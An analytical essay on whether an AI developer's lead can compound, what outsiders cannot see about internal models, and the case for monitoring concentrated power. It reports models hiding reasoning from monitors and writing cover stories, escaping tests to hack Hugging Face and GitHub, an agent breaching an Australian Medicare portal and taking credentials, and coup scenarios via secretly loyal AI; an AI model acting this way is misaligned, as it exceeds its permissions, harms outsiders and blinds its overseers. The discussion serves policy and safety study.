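|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

With φ at 2, the formula gives infinite capability after four months. A real developer would run short of chips, data or easy ideas before then, and φ would fall. But a few months of such growth could first turn a modest lead into a very large one. With φ at 0.5, the relative lead erodes slowly. The ratio is still 1.25 after two years, and the absolute gap between the companies keeps widening even as the ratio falls.

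In practice, developers don't hold k fixed, because they hire people and buy chips every year. If those inputs grow at a steady percentage rate, capability can grow exponentially, and the leader can stay ahead by a constant ratio even with φ below 1. A low φ means Developer A's lead won't run away through its own feedback, but the lead could still last a long time if both companies keep spending.

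### Catching up by learning from the leader

The follower in those equations learns nothing from the company ahead. Real rivals read its publications, hire its staff and imitate its products, and economists call this diffusion. To include it, let the leader's capability L grow at a rate g. The follower's capability F grows at its own rate h, plus s times the gap between them:

dL/dt = gL

dF/dt = hF + s(L − F)

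Write r for the follower's share of the leader's capability, F/L. Combining the two equations gives

dr/dt = s − (s + g − h)r

The share stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at r = s/(s + g − h).

Take some illustrative numbers, all per year. Developer A doubles its capability every four months, so g is 2.08. Developer B's own research doubles its capability every six months, so h is 1.39. Let s be 0.7, which means that diffusion alone would close half the gap in a year if both companies stopped doing research. Then

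r = 0.7 / (0.7 + 2.08 − 1.39) ≈ 0.5

Developer B settles at about half of Developer A's level, one doubling or four months behind, and stays there even though its own research is slower. Without diffusion, its level as a fraction of Developer A's would halve every year. If its own research were as fast as Developer A's, any amount of diffusion would eventually close the gap.

But diffusion has to keep pace with the leader. If Developer A's models cut its doubling time to one month, g rises to 8.32, and with h and s unchanged, Developer B's share settles at about 9 per cent. If φ is above 1, g keeps rising, and no fixed rate of diffusion is enough to keep pace. The 9 per cent figure assumes that only Developer A speeds up, but Developer B has its own AI models and might speed up too.

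### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its research and development AI performs. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0, where AI is not involved, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude worked at level 4 on 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area at level 5, so it has not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without people. Its most-used internal platform was running about 30,000 agents at any one time.

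The rise is striking, but Anthropic's index is new, and the company is assessing its own work using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI's work. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the quarter of tasks that Claude leads were never bottlenecks, the next model would not arrive any sooner.

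In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace, according to the commentator Markus Brinsa in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). By his account, the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic estimated a speed-up by a factor of just under 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible.

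METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read the private version. According to Brinsa, it calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. That figure could be described as "less than twice as fast" or "about twice as fast", though most people would find the first more reassuring. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

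A newer and more thorough measurement has overtaken the August report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the organisation spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main results. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

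A speed-up of 1.9 would cut Developer A's doubling time from four months to about two. Its four-month lead would then amount to a factor of 3.7, up from 2. This assumes, as Cunningham and colleagues do in their calculations, that equal steps on the benchmark scale represent equal percentage gains in capability.

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. This is much harder to believe than the benchmark figure, because people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help, and METR gathered the answers in informal Slack polls and interviews. If everybody did work 12 times as fast and models still improved only about twice as fast, something other than staff time must be holding research back.

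METR's figures cover one company and rest on well-specified tasks, which are easier for AI than open-ended research. More seriously, Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that there was no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, but notes that the company redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR is careful, but outsiders have little beyond its word for this finding. Even so, the report is much better evidence than the company's own statements, and it broadly supports Amodei's September claim that AI had become the main driver of faster progress.

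### Does the feedback sustain itself?

A doubled pace doesn't show that φ is above 1, because the equation holds outside inputs fixed and those inputs have changed greatly. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer that puts that much more computing power into AI research assistants may speed up once and then settle at a new, faster pace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model with essentially the same threshold, in which rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that feedback has become self-sustaining. When a developer crosses the threshold, the change may at first look like ordinary acceleration.

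Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close the industry is. They rearranged the condition that φ exceeds 1 into three quantities whose product must be greater than 1:

- How much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. They put this at 1, because both had been roughly tripling every year.
- How much capability rises when algorithms improve. They put this at 6.5, using the exponential of Epoch AI's index as their measure of capability.
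- How much research effort rises when capability does. Almost no direct evidence exists, so they worked out how large it would have to be.

For feedback to sustain itself, each extra point on Epoch's index would have to add about 15 per cent (1/6.5) to a developer's research effort. They compared this with a survey from early 2026 in which Anthropic's engineers credited Claude with a fourfold gain in productivity, and assumed that AI had given engineers no clear benefit in February 2025. Claude had gained 16 points since then, so the productivity gain was about 9 per cent a point. On these figures, feedback was getting stronger but wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

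The fourfold figure is probably too high. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives a low-confidence guess that the models made staff work about 1.55 times as fast. Over 16 points, that is a gain of less than 3 per cent a point, so the loop would have to be between five and six times stronger to sustain itself.

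But changing a different input, the rate of algorithmic progress, can move the answer the other way. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 1.5-fold a year for small models, 2.5-fold for frontier models, and as high as tenfold. If their other figures stay the same, the 2.5-fold estimate raises the threshold from 15 per cent to about 18, while the tenfold estimate lowers it to about 7, which the 9 per cent they estimated would already exceed. Their calculation also leaves out the revenue loop, which they expect to be slower but which would add to the feedback. In a note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

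It also relies on a survey that predates the internal models METR examined. In the autumn, staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These self-reports should be treated with caution, but taken at face value, a doubling would cross the 15 per cent threshold if fewer than about four and a half index points separated the two models. New figures could therefore quickly change the result.

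The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, is more sceptical. He estimated in September that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, similar to the result from Redwood's guess. His main reasons were that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that each further step would take more effort, computing power and money. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

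Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report has undercut that claim, at least for Anthropic, but he has since found better support for his view of automation. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI on the length of real research tasks that its AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability. That length grew far more slowly between June and October than influential forecasts implied. Naam attributes the gap to the forecasts' reliance on benchmarks, which favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark.

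Naam and METR could both be right. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI might improve quickly at problems with checkable answers while staying mediocre at messy work. Developer A could then pull away in coding and mathematics, and perhaps in finding software flaws, without gaining much in medicine or management. How much narrow progress would advance a research programme depends on how much AI research consists of checkable problems, which people in the field disagree about.

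The evidence suggests that φ has been rising, and the central estimates put it below 1. But those estimates cover only the period before the newest internal models, and modest changes in the inputs reverse the result. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or level off. Better data may not settle the disagreement soon, because the experts began from different assumptions about how AI research works and could interpret the same figures differently.

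### How fast do rivals learn?

There is even less evidence on s. Diffusion certainly happens, and one way is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that distillation can make a smaller company's computing power go several times further, and that Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it illicitly. The best open-weight models have stayed about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, as a healthy rate of diffusion would produce.

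Unfortunately, it is also what a low rate would produce if the followers were good researchers themselves. In the formula above, a follower settles at half the leader's level whenever s equals g − h, whether both are 0.7 or both are 0.1. Rankings of public models can't distinguish these two cases, which would turn out very differently if the leader sped up. Suppose Developer A's doubling time falls from four months to two while h and s stay the same. With s at 0.7, Developer B's share drops from a half to about a fifth. With s at 0.1, it drops to about 4 per cent. (These numbers are illustrations too.)

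The leader can also lower s by keeping secrets. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly on the ground that the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He was worried about safety and also called the information commercially sensitive. He evidently thinks rivals could use it, which suggests that some of the lead consists of ideas they could copy if they knew them.

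Developer A goes further by withholding the model. Developer B can't distil a model it can't query, so it has to hire people who know how Developer A built it or work out the same ideas independently. Developer A's research loop still runs on the withheld model. Zvi points out that anyone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress hasn't changed. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. If Developer A's lead began to grow, its staff could tell well before Developer B or any government could.

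## What outsiders cannot see inside AI developers

Developer A's staff know things about their best model that nobody else does. Some secrecy is normal, since a carmaker doesn't publish test results for next year's engine. But outsiders lack at least four kinds of information about a frontier developer, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for some than for others.

### Four kinds of opacity

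One thing outsiders cannot see is capability, or what a model can do. Nobody outside Developer A has tested its best model, so outsiders don't know whether it could hack a bank or only writes tidier code than the public version.

Outsiders also cannot see what a company uses its model for. The company could have the model design its successor, search other people's software for flaws, trade shares or draft letters to members of parliament, and the company's public products would look the same in every case.

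Outsiders also cannot see who may direct the model or whether anyone checks what they ask it to do. Suppose twenty people are in charge at Developer A. An outsider couldn't tell whether each of them needs a colleague's approval before giving the model a large task, or whether any of them can use it alone at night and delete the records.

Developers may understand a model's reasoning no better than outsiders do. They train many models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Monitoring programs scan this text for signs that a model is cheating or planning something forbidden, but this helps only if the text reflects what produced the answer. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, performed better than earlier models but was also better at avoiding monitoring.

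Trade secret law protects information that is worth money because competitors don't have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. This clearly covers the test results of an unreleased model and much of a company's research plan. It is a poor fit for information about control, such as how many people at Developer A may work unsupervised, because knowing that would hardly help Developer B build a better model. It also can't cover reasoning that nobody at the company understands.

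How a model is used and who controls it matter more than its capability to anyone worried about power. Two companies might have equally strong hidden models. One gives access to thousands of researchers, and its board can inspect their requests, while the other gives access only to its three founders, who answer to nobody. Testing the models would not reveal who has access to each one or who oversees its use.

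### How internal use differs from release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is the fullest account of internal deployment. It was written by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. They define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, though the term usually also covers a company's in-house use of a model it sells. They expect an internal model to differ from a public one in its safeguards, who has access to it, and what those people do with it.

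Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, but their own researchers often work with a "helpful-only" version that refuses nothing. An internal model may also have permissions that no customer's model would get, such as access to the company's code and computing clusters, or the ability to change the software that trains and monitors it. The company has less reason to test an internal model thoroughly, because customers won't see its failures.

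An AI developer might give access to an internal model to the whole company, selected teams or a few leaders. Limiting access to a small group lowers the risk of theft and careless use, but leaves fewer people to notice abuse. For example, Stix and colleagues describe how an employee who could freely rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request, could tell the model always to act in that employee's interest.

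Much of this was informed guesswork in 2025, as they acknowledged, because companies published so little about their internal models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two real cases since then, which OpenAI disclosed within days of each other in July 2026. In one, models without their usual guardrails escaped from a security test and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and held the answers to the test. In the other, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

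Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such accidents to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Such accidents weaken Developer A's best defence of its privacy, that people who dislike the company can avoid dealing with it.

### Power that builds up unseen

Stix and colleagues worry about accidents, and they also describe how a company, or a few people in it, could gain great power before anyone outside noticed.

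A company could use its best model to automate AI research. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year and the model triples this to a factor of nine, a year's normal progress takes six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. Each new model then replaces the last as the company's researcher, so the pace may rise again. If the gains come from better software, the company needs no new data centres, and outsiders watching for construction or chip orders see nothing unusual.

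The company now has a workforce that it can copy and that never sleeps or strikes. It could out-compete ordinary firms in almost any business, faster than regulators could respond. It might gain political power without anyone planning it, as governments came to depend on it for advice or defence. Or a few people might seize power deliberately. In one version, an executive and some trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the next model first use it for small personal advantages, and eventually against an elected government. They would need very few accomplices, whereas ordinary plotters need many, any of whom might refuse or leave a paper trail.

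The scenario's early steps are more convincing than its later ones. A company can speed up its research in private, as Anthropic's internal models have shown, and it can move chips it already owns from one purpose to another without outsiders noticing. But a firm that came to dominate one industry after another would have to sell things, and its customers, its rivals and the tax authorities would notice. A government might be slow to admit that it depended on a company, but it would know which company it was paying. Power is most likely to stay hidden where it works by stealth, as hacking does. The whole scenario also needs faster progress than most current estimates of the feedback support.

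Automated research could also remove the people who might report wrongdoing. Outsiders often learn of a company's wrongdoing because an employee objects, resigns or talks to a journalist, and a company whose research is mostly done by AI needs fewer employees. Suppose that 200 employees know about a serious abuse and that each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 per cent. If only 20 employees know, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent.

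Real employees influence one another, and leaders who wanted to hide something would choose discreet colleagues, so 33 per cent may be too high. Developers could also come to employ fewer people without any sinister motive, because AI is cheaper than researchers and people who insist on reading everything slow it down.

A writer at Redwood Research guesses in *How useful is the information you get* that being a technical employee at an AI company closes more than half the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outside researcher and the company's chief executive. On that estimate, the company's researchers are the largest group outside its leadership who know roughly what is going on.

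Automation might instead make each remaining researcher so productive that companies hire more of them, at least for a while. A company could also use AI systems to audit its own decisions and report abuses to its board. That might work well if the board chose the auditors' instructions, but much less well if the executives did.

### How far ahead are the hidden models?

For now, human insiders still talk to outsiders. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, draws on conversations with more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use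 only, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

The sources also described the fourth kind of opacity, in which the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote what Mills calls a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. During training, developers reward models for passing tests, and a capable model can learn to earn the reward by cheating.

Two dozen sources are a lot for one article, but readers can't tell how many had used the models and how many had only heard about them. Employees who want their company to slow down also have a reason to stress the danger. The companies' replies give the sources' concerns some support. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead, which suggests there was something to worry about. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to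 new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Mathematics provides better evidence of capability. Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected to the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line without access to the model that found it. But the companies chose which results to publish, so these proofs establish only the minimum that the models can do, and the public learned nothing from them about who else was using the models or for what.

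An internal model can be "far more powerful" than public ones while being only months ahead. Most estimates of the internal-external gap, between the best model a developer uses itself and the best it offers to the public, range from weeks to months. ChinaTalk allowed about two months for it. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it in 2023. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, claimed that the models in its laboratories were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models*. These cases are too few to show a trend, but they don't suggest that companies have been holding models back for longer over time.

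The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks they soon will. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) starts from the point that as progress speeds up, the same delay hides more and a four-month lead is worth more, because more progress happens in the same time. A commenter in *speculating on secret intelligence explosions 1*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that if companies kept to their usual release schedule while research accelerated, outsiders would see sudden jumps where staff saw steady improvement.

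Patel also expects the delay to grow, because releasing a model is so much work. The company has to build filters against misuse, design an interface, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, consult its lawyers, and train the model to make slides and animations that its own researchers don't need. This takes effort away from building the next model. If each release also threatens another group of office jobs, the company may fear a public backlash that it could avoid by keeping the model to itself. And a company that expects to reach superintelligence first would earn far more from that than from a few extra months of sales.

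The financial argument for withholding models is the least persuasive. Frontier developers need a great deal of money now for chips, and their investors will want to see sales. Three companies released flagship models within ten days in November, and if one had stopped releasing models, its customers could have moved to the other two. Giving up this year's revenue for the reward of finishing first makes sense only for a company that is confident it will finish first, and the typical lead on Epoch AI's index has lasted seven weeks. Secrecy can also provoke governments, as OpenAI found out in Australia in September.

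The gap in capability will probably widen if research keeps accelerating, because no one has to change their behaviour for that to happen. A longer delay is plausible mainly for a company far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals' products. Developer A, with its four-month lead, is closer to that position than any real company is known to be.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government computer system. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions.

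The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server. It retrieved internal files and wrote some of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that it accessed anyone's medical records.

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the Medicare breach. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The team was reviewing billions of past test and training runs because of the attack on Hugging Face, and might not have done so otherwise.

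Another four weeks passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying it spent them "validating and investigating the facts". At 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, it emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that staff checked this inbox once a day. They saw the message on 11 September and took the portal offline on the 15th. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on the 19th.

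On 16 September, OpenAI published reports on six other cases of misbehaving models. Tom's Hardware points out that the company's rules allow slower disclosure of incidents affecting outsiders, for security reasons, so the people with the most at stake could be among the last to hear.

The email's content was also a problem. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, the passwords and keys that open other parts of a system. According to ACS, a government briefing of 18 September repeated this. But OpenAI said in its 28 September statement, relayed by IT-Online, that the model had retrieved credentials. The company may have learned more in between. Even so, the account that Australian officials had from the company whose model broke into their system was incomplete for eighteen days.

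OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, where he described the breaches as accidental and "not super sophisticated". He added that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

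This incident had minor effects, and nobody was using the model to gain power, but it is still a useful test of what outsiders would need to know. A list of OpenAI's internal projects would not have alerted Australia, because looking up health statistics sounds harmless. A duty to report incidents at once could have prevented the four-week delay after OpenAI found the breach, but not the eight weeks before that, when the company didn't know about it either. Only closer monitoring of the agent's actions could have shortened that earlier period. The government was to blame for the final nine days of delay.

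### Which secrets are justified

Security is the best reason for secrecy. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model, and access can leak by accident. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that in July 2025 an American government staffer leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models this way. Developers have equally good reasons to hide their training methods, ways around their safeguards, and flaws that a model has found in other people's software, at least until its makers fix them.

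A developer can also be right to keep a dangerous model from the public, but that doesn't mean the model is safe to use in-house. Patel argues that a model whose safeguards aren't good enough for ordinary users is even more dangerous when it is building its own successor, because it could plant hidden faults in the next generation. *Beware delaying public deployment* likewise warns that once a model with bad aims has fully automated AI research, a ban on releasing it will probably come too late. If a company withholds a model because it might do harm, that risk is also a reason for someone outside the company to know about the model.

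Most security arguments against disclosure concern telling the public or a rival, and they are weaker against telling a trustworthy official. Stix and colleagues describe how an American chemical manufacturer that wants to test-market a new substance must show the Environmental Protection Agency that it poses no unreasonable risk, and state how much it will make and how many people it will expose. The manufacturer does not have to give its competitors the recipe. An official can leak, so the case for sharing is stronger for a summary of what a model can do than for instructions on how to build it.

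A company can justify keeping some uses of its AI model secret more easily than others. It can reasonably hide which research ideas the model is testing. It has a much weaker claim to hide whether the model is probing other organisations' computers or helping to influence elections, because those activities affect people who never agreed to them.

Secrecy about who has control is the hardest to defend. Developer A might withhold the names of the twenty people who have it, since spies could bribe or threaten them. But disclosing how many there are, whether each can act alone, and who reads the records of what they do wouldn't help a thief or teach Developer B anything about training models. Refusing to disclose these facts would mainly protect the twenty people from questions.

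A company can't reveal a model's hidden reasoning, because it doesn't understand that reasoning itself, but it can reveal how often its monitoring fails. It may have to keep the details of its tests private so that future models don't learn to beat them, but it protects only itself when it tells the public its safeguards work while its own staff are finding cover stories in the model's reasoning.

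## The argument for monitoring a fairly earned advantage

Developer A's lead may be growing, and outsiders would be slow to notice if it were. This alone doesn't justify government monitoring, since many companies grow out of public view without harming anyone. The argument for monitoring needs further premises, and listing them makes the weak ones easier to find.

1. Developer A's advantage gives it power over people who never agreed to it, or may soon do so.
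2. Such power should answer to those people, however its holder came by it.
3. They cannot hold it to account without information that they lack.
4. If the lead compounds, waiting for visible abuse may mean acting too late.
5. Monitoring costs less than the harm we can expect it to avert.

If all five are true, the public should monitor the advantage. None of them depends on Developer A having done anything wrong.

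The argument still depends on five premises. Someone who gave each an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would think it only 33 per cent likely that all five are true (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That is too pessimistic, because the premise about cost already allows for doubt about the danger, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. But the argument can still be doubtful even if each premise sounds reasonable.

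### Power over people who never agreed to it

Cotra expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police officers need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. Auditors may need it to spot frauds too fast and subtle for a person to follow. This works as long as the defenders' systems are about as good as the attackers'. If one company's AI became vastly better than every other system, outsiders could defend themselves only by using that company's product. In Cotra's example, they would rely "entirely on Claude" to protect themselves from Claude.

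A company in that position could train its AI to be secretly loyal to the chief executive, then sell it to the police and the army. Or it could keep the AI in-house, as Developer A does, and use it to develop weapons that threaten even the American military. Cotra says that either outcome depends on how sharply AI speeds up research.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, covers similar topics in more detail and describes three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. They could build secret loyalties into AI systems, which would pass those loyalties on to the systems they helped to design. Or they could keep the best abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking for themselves. Only the third danger, exclusive access, describes Developer A today.

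Forethought estimates that if AI systems became as efficient as the human brain, a company could run between one and ten billion copies of them by 2030. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person, so the company would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, which is far beyond today's systems. It doesn't assume that only one company leads, or that the AI has aims of its own. The dangers it describes could arise even if the company gained its advantage fairly.

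*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, November 2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Developer A's twenty decision-makers would be a small enough group to count. But most of the risk involves a head of government, and the routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent.

Both figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that both conditions hold should halve the figures, to about 12 and 4 per cent, before adding any risk from other futures. The estimates also have wide ranges, and they combine gut feelings with the results of a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. They come from a post that first appeared in Forethought's newsletter,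 so they aren't an independent check on Forethought's paper.

The lower figure, which seems to make monitoring companies less urgent, already depends on somebody watching them. nonplus thinks a company would struggle to seize control because its own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company leader gets into a position to seize control in 20 cases out of 100, and the government fails to stop 40 per cent of those attempts. The leader would then succeed in 8 per cent of cases. If the company's power grew out of sight and the government failed 60 per cent of the time, that would rise to 12 per cent.

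A sceptic can reply that this argument concerns machines nobody has built, and that power is still widely spread. 80,000 Hours points out that no company earns even 1 per cent of the world's income and that over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Governments can also pressure AI companies. Dwarkesh Patel's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* recounts that in 2026 the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Patel thought Anthropic could survive this. He also doubted that such threats would keep working, because once AI is part of everything technology companies make, many might give up their defence contracts rather than their AI supplier.

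Forethought's loyal machines also face a practical objection. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes leaders who no longer need human supporters, but *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* points out that AI systems will need engineers and data scientists to run them for the foreseeable future, and that people with jobs to protect can resist. A Chinese system called Zero Trust flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism by comparing government databases, until local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it was watching. This is a good reason to doubt that any ruler could soon do without people entirely. It is less reassuring about Developer A, where a plotter might have to win over only twenty people.

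*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a more general objection, that every step from an initial failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence. People who hand important decisions to AI, for example, may still be able to take them back. The same caution applies to concentration. A few people may hold a great deal of capability for years while courts, elections and rival companies keep them in check, and anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why all of those checks would fail.

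That is right, so Developer A's lead should not be treated as a disaster in progress. But the premise is only about power, which can matter long before a catastrophe. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she expects softer methods than robot armies, such as turning public opinion against opponents or making deals with other powerful organisations. Elections could continue but matter less and less. She also said that if AI stayed at its present level forever, she would worry only about moderate concentration, of a kind that has occurred before.

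A lead over rivals may not be the main source of the danger. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* names two drivers, AI that does people's work and a runaway lead in research, and calls the first the main one, because people whose labour nobody needs lose their leverage. If so, five evenly matched companies could together leave the public as powerless as one company could. Anyone monitoring Developer A would then need to know who commands its AI workforce as well as how far ahead it is.

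The current evidence supports a modest version of the premise. Downloadable models can already write working attacks on a widely used browser, so a developer with a better model probably has some power over people who aren't its customers. The claim that such power could soon rival a state's depends on a research loop that may never become strong enough.

### The East India Company

A private company has held the power of a state before. England's East India Company began as a trading business in 1600, and by the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India. Mukunda writes in a Bloomberg column that it minted coins, ran courts and commanded about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army had. The company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765 and later increased them during a famine that killed at least a million people.

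The company also had influence at home. Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* reports the historian William Dalrymple's claim that about 40 per cent of members of Parliament were shareholders. Mukunda gives a lower figure, that almost a quarter of the Commons in the 1770s held the company's shares or took its money. By either figure, many of the people who were supposed to restrain the company profited from it.

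The company is a seriously flawed precedent for Developer A, though, because its advantage was never fairly earned. DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* notes that the company's charter let it found colonies and wage war from the start, and that it used violence from its first voyage. Its history is therefore no evidence that a company with a clean record deserves scrutiny. Today's technology firms have no armies or conquered territory. DT Next still puts them on a level with the company at its height, partly because Nvidia's stock-market value of over $5 trillion is about the same as Germany's annual output. But a stock-market value reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, while a country's annual output is what it produces in one, so the comparison makes Nvidia look far more like a state than it is.

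The East India Company's history is more useful for showing how long a state can take to master a corporation. In 1773 Parliament passed a law that made the company's directors show ministers their letters about revenue and military affairs, which was a form of monitoring. In 1788 it put Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, on trial, and the Lords acquitted him seven years later. Britain took over the company's territories only in 1858, after a bloody rebellion, 93 years after the company had gained Bengal's taxes. Dalrymple is right that states can master corporations, but Britain took most of a century to master this one, even though it had been reading the company's letters for 85 years. Indians, who had the most to complain of, saw none of the letters and had no vote.

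### The kindly master and the gentle giant

Even if Developer A has power over outsiders, we still need a reason to think it owes them anything. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit offers one in *Republicanism* (1997), where he asks whether a slave with a kind master is free. The master never beats her or gives her an order she dislikes, and she may go through her whole life doing as she pleases. Pettit thinks she is still unfree, because she does everything with the master's permission and nobody would stop him if he withdrew it.

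Pettit calls this domination. One person dominates another if he has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is in a position to make. The kind master has this capacity, so he dominates even though he doesn't interfere. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the person interfering to take account of the interests of the people he interferes with. A tax that citizens can contest and repeal interferes with them, but it doesn't dominate them because the interference isn't arbitrary.

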